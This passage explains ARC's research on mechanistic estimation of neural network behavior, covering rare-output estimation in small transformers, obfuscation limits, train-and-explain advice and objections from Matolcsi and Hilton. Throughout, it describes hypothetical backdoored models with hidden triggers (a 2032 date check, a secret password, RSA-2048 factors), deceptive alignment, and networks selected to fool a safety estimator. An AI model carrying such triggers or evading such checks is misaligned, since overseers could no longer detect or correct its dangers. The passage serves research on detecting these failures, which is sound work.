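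So the structure that training adds has a description of acceptable length in this case, at least up to that level of accuracy. The estimator must still add up the products quickly enough. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, sampling takes so long that the estimator can add them by brute force in the same time. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC needs a faster method. One idea is to drop an arrangement as soon as part of the calculation produces a tensor with a small operator norm, which limits how much the tensor can magnify anything multiplied by it. ARC says such an arrangement cannot add much to the sum.

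The obstacle here is the time needed to use the explanation, not its size. ARC also acknowledges that the finished algorithm would probably be complex, which might make it slower than sampling in practice. The setting is a network with only two layers of weights, one of them untrained, and ARC has yet to extend the method to deeper networks, hidden layers of ordinary width, or networks in which every layer is trained.

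Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that good small examples of turning structure into advice would be a huge win for the research program, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag."

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have estimated some probabilities for trained language models without analyzing all of their weights. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a small transformer ranks a particular token highest when this happens too rarely to measure by ordinary sampling. According to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the models had one to four layers and the inputs were sequences of independently chosen tokens. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

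One method, quadratic logit decomposition, applies a presumption of independence to the model's last hidden layer. It runs the model on a sample of inputs and splits the layer's activity on each input into two parts, one along a single direction chosen for the target token and the other containing the rest. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. With 10,000 runs, this gives 100 million combinations, but a sorting trick removes the need to check each one.

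The main alternative was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input is ten times as likely under the new distribution, it counts for a tenth as much. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found a weakness in that approach after testing the same methods on models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero. The 2024 study had scored the methods after adjusting their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a scoring rule that can handle zeros without this adjustment.

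They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the activity just before the model's output and draws points from it. At each stage, it keeps the points that come closest to producing the target token and replaces the others with altered copies of the ones it kept. If half the points survive each stage, the method can reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion in 30 stages.

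When overestimates and underestimates by the same factor counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it did better than the new method when underestimates counted much more. Parulekar and Liu attribute this tendency to its presumption of independence. Quadratic logit decomposition first makes the components of the activity uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be related, as X, Y and Z were in the earlier example.

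The new method also assumes independence, but between the components of the activity in its fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch between this distribution and the real activity at the extremes. The shape assumed for each component also mattered. When they were tuning the method, replacing their heavy-tailed distribution with a normal one typically made the error score about five times as high. The measured probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs used to measure it.

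These estimates are useful, but they are not heuristic explanations in ARC's sense. Both methods that use activity inside the model measure it on sampled inputs and assume that activity on other inputs follows a similar pattern. ARC would allow sampling to learn what kinds of inputs a model receives, because nobody has optimized the world's data to look safe, but not to learn how the model responds, because training may have optimized those responses to look safe.

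The methods also examine only the end of the calculation. Hilton gives the example that ARC wants to catch a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. If no sampled input leads the model to that conclusion, the activity in its last layer may not show what it would do then. An explanation of the earlier layers might reveal the check for the year, and Hilton hopes for methods that use those layers much more. He also called the distinction between methods that look inside a model and those that don't "a little bit arbitrary," since importance sampling uses the model's gradients to choose inputs.

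Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees. Some of the extreme points their method generates may not correspond to any real input, and they have not tested the method on larger models or natural text.

Nobody can yet make a mechanistic estimate of even ordinary performance for today's large language models, meaning one based on analyzing how the model works. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6's accuracy on math problems randomly generated from a simple distribution, which researchers can so far find only by running the model.

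## The cost of finding an explanation and of trusting it

The mechanistic estimates that work so far either need no advice or use advice that people worked out by hand for one small network. A network with billions of weights would need an automatic search for π, and a critic could object that heuristic explanations merely hide most of the computation in that search.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), names finding explanations as the likely main technical risk and considers whether ARC's whole plan is a "shell game" that only moves the difficulty around. It answers that once there is a formal definition of an explanation, finding one becomes a search with a clear goal, whereas much of AI alignment lacks a definition of what to look for. Such a definition would make the problem clearer, but the search could still be infeasible.

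### Short explanations that nobody can find

The hidden signs in a random matrix are probably one case of a short explanation that is infeasible to find. A more worrying case comes from program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that it still works but its code no longer reveals how. The relevant form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Most cryptographers believe that this is possible for any program, as ARC notes in its June 2026 overview, and a neural network is a kind of program.

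Suppose a program is harmless unless it receives a secret 128-bit password. The program stores a 256-bit string, y, instead of the password. Its author calculated y from the password with a pseudorandom generator, a function whose outputs no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random strings. The program runs each input through the generator and misbehaves if the result is y.

Suppose instead that y is truly random. The generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so almost certainly no password leads to y and the program never misbehaves. Once obfuscated, it is indistinguishable from an obfuscated program of the same length with no password check. No efficient test can tell a random y from a calculated one either, so no efficient test of the obfuscated code can tell the dangerous program from a harmless one.

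The password is a very short explanation of the dangerous behavior. Whoever wrote the program knows it, but someone who has only the obfuscated code has no efficient way to find it, or even to learn that it exists. A random input matches the password about once in 2^128 draws, so missing it would barely affect an estimate of average performance. But it would invalidate an assurance that the program never misbehaves, since somebody who knows the password can type it in.

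If obfuscation is possible, no efficient method that uses only a network's final weights can work for every network. This is a worst-case limit. Ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate, and real networks may be much easier to interpret.

### Building the explanation during training

Whoever wrote the dangerous program saw the password before obfuscating the code. ARC hopes to do something similar with networks by watching training and adding each piece of structure to the advice as it enters the weights.

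The post in which ARC introduced the matching sampling principle gives a version of it called "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights, θ = T(s). The seed fixes the starting weights and every random choice of training data. For each T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice, π = E(s), with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

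G must then match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts. Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole training run. If E takes as long as T, it doubles the developer's bill. ARC calls this a 100% tax and a small price for avoiding catastrophe. The formula allows any constant factor, so an E that took ten times as long as T would also satisfy it, and the developer would pay 11 times as much as for training alone.

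ARC's early post gives a counting argument that finding an explanation should take no longer than finding the network. If the network is found by trying weights at random, and the explanation takes no more bits to write than the network, then trying explanations at random should take no more attempts. With 20 bits each, either search needs about a million tries. The same reasoning could apply step by step. If a small change improves the network, an equally small change might update the explanation.

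Real training uses gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every weight at once and is vastly faster than trying weights at random. The counting argument doesn't guarantee that a search for explanations would speed up as much. ARC considered it very plausible that an argument for step-by-step search would extend to gradient descent, but the post doesn't show that it does.

Some explanations are also longer than the thing they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to state. Explaining some correlation on the grid might still require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC responds with the example of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders can cause a large correlation only if the grid is big enough for them to arise often by chance. A search that examines as many random cells as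 the simulation does should therefore find gliders too. In this case, the time needed to run the system, rather than the size of its rule, limits how long the search takes.

The post also argues that a failure to find explanations efficiently would be a problem for other approaches too. Suppose a network can either keep people safe or tamper with the cameras so that they appear safe. If no efficient search can find what distinguishes the two kinds of action, it may also be infeasible to train a detector, even with perfectly labeled examples. At the time, ARC had neither a strong argument that the search is feasible in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

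Later results have added little evidence about how hard it is to find advice. The random products that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied needed no advice, so that work did not test the search for it. ARC expects updating the advice during training to be much harder than handling random networks. The one partial success is the network with a trained second layer. ARC also has a more general idea, which is to use compression as advice, but it says it is unclear whether an explaining process would have enough time to find the compression.

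Christiano considers it much less certain that explanations can be found than that they exist. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, so he hopes that gradient descent can also explain the patterns it finds. When he returned to ARC in 2026, he put the chance of this below 50%.

Even if the bet succeeds, it covers only networks whose training someone can observe or repeat. Someone who downloads trained weights with no record of the training would still have to analyze code that might be unreadable.

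Researchers also have to invent the estimator G, though only once for each architecture. Hilton and colleagues had hoped to hand much of this work to AI systems, which work much better with precise properties than with an informal word like "mechanistic". If some mechanistic estimator always beat sampling, AI systems could search for estimators that beat sampling. The counterexample from OpenAI's model ruled out the strongest form of this hope. Beating sampling was also never a perfect substitute for being mechanistic, because some refined sampling methods, which aren't mechanistic, often beat plain sampling in the same way.

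In their December 2026 note, Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample only slightly lowered their confidence in the matching sampling principle. They had spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture, and now consider that a strategic mistake because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling it. ARC has since moved effort toward conceptual work, writing and infrastructure for using more capable AI systems.

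### Advice that the estimator cannot check

A compact proof's bound holds even if the interpretation behind it is mistaken. ARC's conjectures don't guarantee this for G's estimate, because they allow G to accept the claims in π without checking them. If those claims are wrong, the estimate is wrong too.

ARC doesn't demand more because a network might have an unusual average output purely by chance. Suppose that each setting of the weights gives an independent random function, with a coin flip for each input deciding whether the output is 0 or 1. Let the weights take up 1,000 bits, and let there be 2^20 (about a million) possible inputs. The average output of a typical function is then within about 0.0005 of one half. But there are 2^1,000 functions, and the one with the highest average is about 37 standard deviations above one half, at 0.518. If training happens to select that function,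 there is no structure in it that explains its high average.

An estimator G that uses only the fact that the function is random will run as many inputs as it can and count each of the rest as one half. With about 1,700 runs, sampling has a typical error of 0.012. To match that, G must run about 350,000 inputs, which is a third of the total and 200 times as many as sampling needs. This disadvantage grows in proportion to the number of bits in the weights, because each extra bit doubles the number of functions to choose from, and the most extreme one then lies further from one half.

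The advice can remove the handicap by stating that this function is unlucky and by how much. But G cannot verify the statement without running a large share of the inputs, and its rules forbid it to draw conclusions from a sample. ARC therefore lets G take the statement on trust. The alternative, ARC estimates, is to require verifiable advice and multiply G's time limit by |θ|, the size of the weights:

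O(|θ|/ε²) · Time(M_θ).

For a network with a billion weights, this factor is at least a billion, so an estimate that sampling could match in one second might take 32 years. Matching an estimate from 10,000 runs of the network on single tokens could take as much computation as 10 trillion runs. Training the network on 20 billion tokens takes about as much as 60 billion runs, so one verified estimate could take about 170 times as much computation as the training. ARC does not expect anyone to be able to do this much extra computation in practice.

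ARC also argues that nobody needs to verify the advice if it comes from a trustworthy process. If training picked the unlucky function by checking many candidates, E had access to that search, so its advice can describe it accurately. If ARC can prove that, for some architecture, E and G together give accurate estimates on average over seeds, the advice from each run needs no separate check.

That argument is sound, but it requires a theorem about E. ARC has proved such accuracy only for random systems, where there is no advice to trust. The guarantee would also hold only on average over seeds, so it could fail for a few of them. A regulator who received weights and advice from a developer would have to trust that the developer had run E correctly, or repeat the training run to check.

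### Relations that nobody noticed

Advice can also be true but leave out a relation that matters. A proof avoids this risk because it allows for every interaction in advance.

Take 100 errors of size 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the typical total is √100 × 0.1 = 1. If the signs always agree, it is 10. Suppose that the network fails whenever the total exceeds 8, and consider a case in between, where the signs are unrelated on nearly all inputs but all agree on one input in a million:

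| Signs of the errors | Typical total | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated on every input | 1 | about 2 in 10^18 |
| All the same on one input in a million, otherwise unrelated | 1.00005 | 1 in 2 million |
| All the same on every input | 10 | 1 in 2 |

(When the signs agree, they are equally likely to be all positive or all negative.)

In the middle case, the presumption of independence estimates the typical total almost perfectly, but it underestimates the probability of failure by a factor of about 300 billion. The correlation between any two errors is only one millionth, so a search for correlated pairs would probably miss it. Testing the network on 100,000 random inputs would find no failures about 95% of the time. A proof that allows for a total of 10 would never have shown the network to be safe.

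The estimate for ARC's hypothetical detector with three one-in-a-million conditions has the same weakness. If one cause always produces all three together, the probability of an alarm is one in a million instead of one in 10^18.

Sampling can check estimates of ordinary behavior. If an estimate of average accuracy differs from the accuracy on a large sample, the advice must be missing something. But sampling usually finds no rare events, so it won't reveal that an estimate for them is wrong.

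Optimizing a network also makes missed relations more likely. By chance, 100 random signs all agree once in 2^99 tries, but selecting for such a coincidence takes only about 99 bits of optimization, far less than the information in a billion weights. Training would not normally select for this directly, but it does favor weights that make the network look good, and some harmful arrangements might look good on every tested input. ARC worries especially about deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training because it has concluded that this serves some other goal.

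Michael Winer's June 2026 overview for ARC describes the remedy as dividing the network into simple pieces that are uncorrelated, as far as a well-informed observer with limited computing time can tell. Analyzing one neuron at a time would not be enough, because the deception would lie in how neurons interact. Winer grants that an estimate can be terrible if the assumption that the pieces are uncorrelated fails. ARC claims that some further piece of advice would then repair the estimate, but the person relying on it may not know that it needs repair.

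ARC's plan would train the network to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. This training would reward the network both for being safer and for containing dangers that the estimator misses. So the estimator has to be accurate even on networks that training has, in effect, selected to fool it. An estimator that is accurate on average over random weights may not be accurate on these networks.

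### What an explanation may take for granted

Most of what a language model has learned is about the world, and its weights do not contain the reasons those things are true. David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very skeptical of its plan, thinks this is where the plan is most likely to fail. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American political history, so an explanation of the network can only record that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data.

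But if an explanation may record some facts without explaining them, it needs a rule about which ones. An explanation that simply recorded that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to would match every test, but it would also hide a deceptive model. Matolcsi saw no clear way to reject this record while still accepting other unexplained facts.

He also worried that the search for an explanation might spend effort on the wrong facts. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search rewarded for finding such connections might spend its time rediscovering Newton's physics, which the network never learned. The search could then take arbitrarily longer than training and run out of time before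 it reached anything related to deception. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation should contain no more knowledge than the network does. Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise, especially for tiny networks such as those that find the second-largest number, where it seems meaningless to talk about what the network understands.

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended these posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's plan. Replying to Matolcsi, he agreed that explaining everything seems incredibly daunting but still thought it a promising target. He saw the best case for the research as a theory of heuristic arguments developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a theory would probably be useful for something even if ARC's specific plans for using it changed.

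Hilton at first thought the problem of facts about the world could wait. After further discussion, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. A second network can generate the inputs to make them formal, but it has also learned from real data, so it raises the same problem. Hilton still expected this problem to be no harder than explaining purely mathematical behavior, and easier to work on once ARC could explain such behavior.

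In 2025, ARC was willing to record some logical facts without explaining them, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That was dangerous, because "the model tells the truth" might then be recorded without explanation too. ARC took a bolder position in 2026, according to a later reply to Matolcsi's post, apparently by Christiano. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation and to record only facts about the data. For example, a mechanistic estimate should predict how much less likely a model is to win a chess game after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out a number of games would.

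Under the new position, ARC would also not have to choose which behaviors to explain, because the advice would cover all the structure that the network has learned. A network with a trillion weights would have a single π of about a trillion parameters for answering typical questions. A question that takes n bits to specify might need about n more bits of advice. π would leave out unimportant details that have no structure, and G would compute them if given enough time. Much of the work that Matolcsi wanted to budget in the search for explanations thus becomes part of computing the estimate.

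The reply proposes learning from the data whatever facts about the world are needed to predict the network's training score, and preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of the network represents it. The fact that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation should derive it from simpler facts. The same approach would cover tools that a model uses. For instance, an explanation could record that a calculator returns correct answers.

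This is a reasonable way to separate the two examples, but it depends on a measure of simplicity that ARC has not yet specified or tested. In an earlier exchange, another commenter argued that training already makes such choices, since networks trained by gradient descent memorize names and learn general rules for falling fruit without explicit instruction. Matolcsi replied that training only has to produce good performance, whereas an explanation must also reveal scheming that contributes nothing to performance. The 2026 reply acknowledges that the new position makes the whole plan look much more ambitious and shifts the difficulty to the plan's earlier steps.

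### Sampling the world but not the network

Facts about the data have to come from samples. ARC accepts sampling for this purpose but not for studying the network, since training may have optimized the network to look safe. In June 2026, ARC gave an example in which the inputs come from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The method estimates the mean from samples, then calculates mechanistically how the network responds to the whole distribution. Suppose that the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the network fails whenever the input exceeds 3, which happens with probability 0.00135. With 1,000 samples, counting failures gives a typical error of 0.00116, nearly as large as the probability itself. Estimating the mean and calculating the rest gives a typical error of 0.00014, which counting would need about 69,000 samples to match.

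The gain comes from knowing the shape of the distribution. If real inputs have more extreme values than a normal distribution, the calculation will underestimate failures, as Parulekar and Liu's method sometimes did for language models. ARC also makes an exception for data that somebody has deliberately poisoned. It is harder to distinguish nature from the network when inputs come from other AI models or from people trying to cause a failure, because those inputs are also products of optimization.

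Winer reports that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though in the months before June 2026 the problem went from having no clear approach to being a series of specific technical questions.

### Probabilities smaller than the error

Another of Matolcsi's objections, which Hilton counted among the most serious, is that a small probability can disappear in the error of the estimate. The matching sampling principle doesn't prevent this, because it allows a squared error of about p/N for an event with probability p, where N is the number of samples to match. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², so it meets this limit whenever p is less than 1/N, meaning that the event is expected less than once in N samples. ARC expects good estimators to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

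An extreme case is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Anyone who factored the number could trigger the bad behavior, but a random 1,024-bit number has only about a one in 10^308 chance of being a given factor. Any practical estimate of the danger over random inputs would therefore round to zero, and training the model to lower the estimate would leave the trigger in place.

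To remove such a trigger, ARC would need to estimate how the model behaves on inputs that contain the correct factors, even though nobody can yet produce such an input. ARC therefore wants a way to describe input distributions that are too hard to sample from, and it lists this among the technical issues its plan still has to address.
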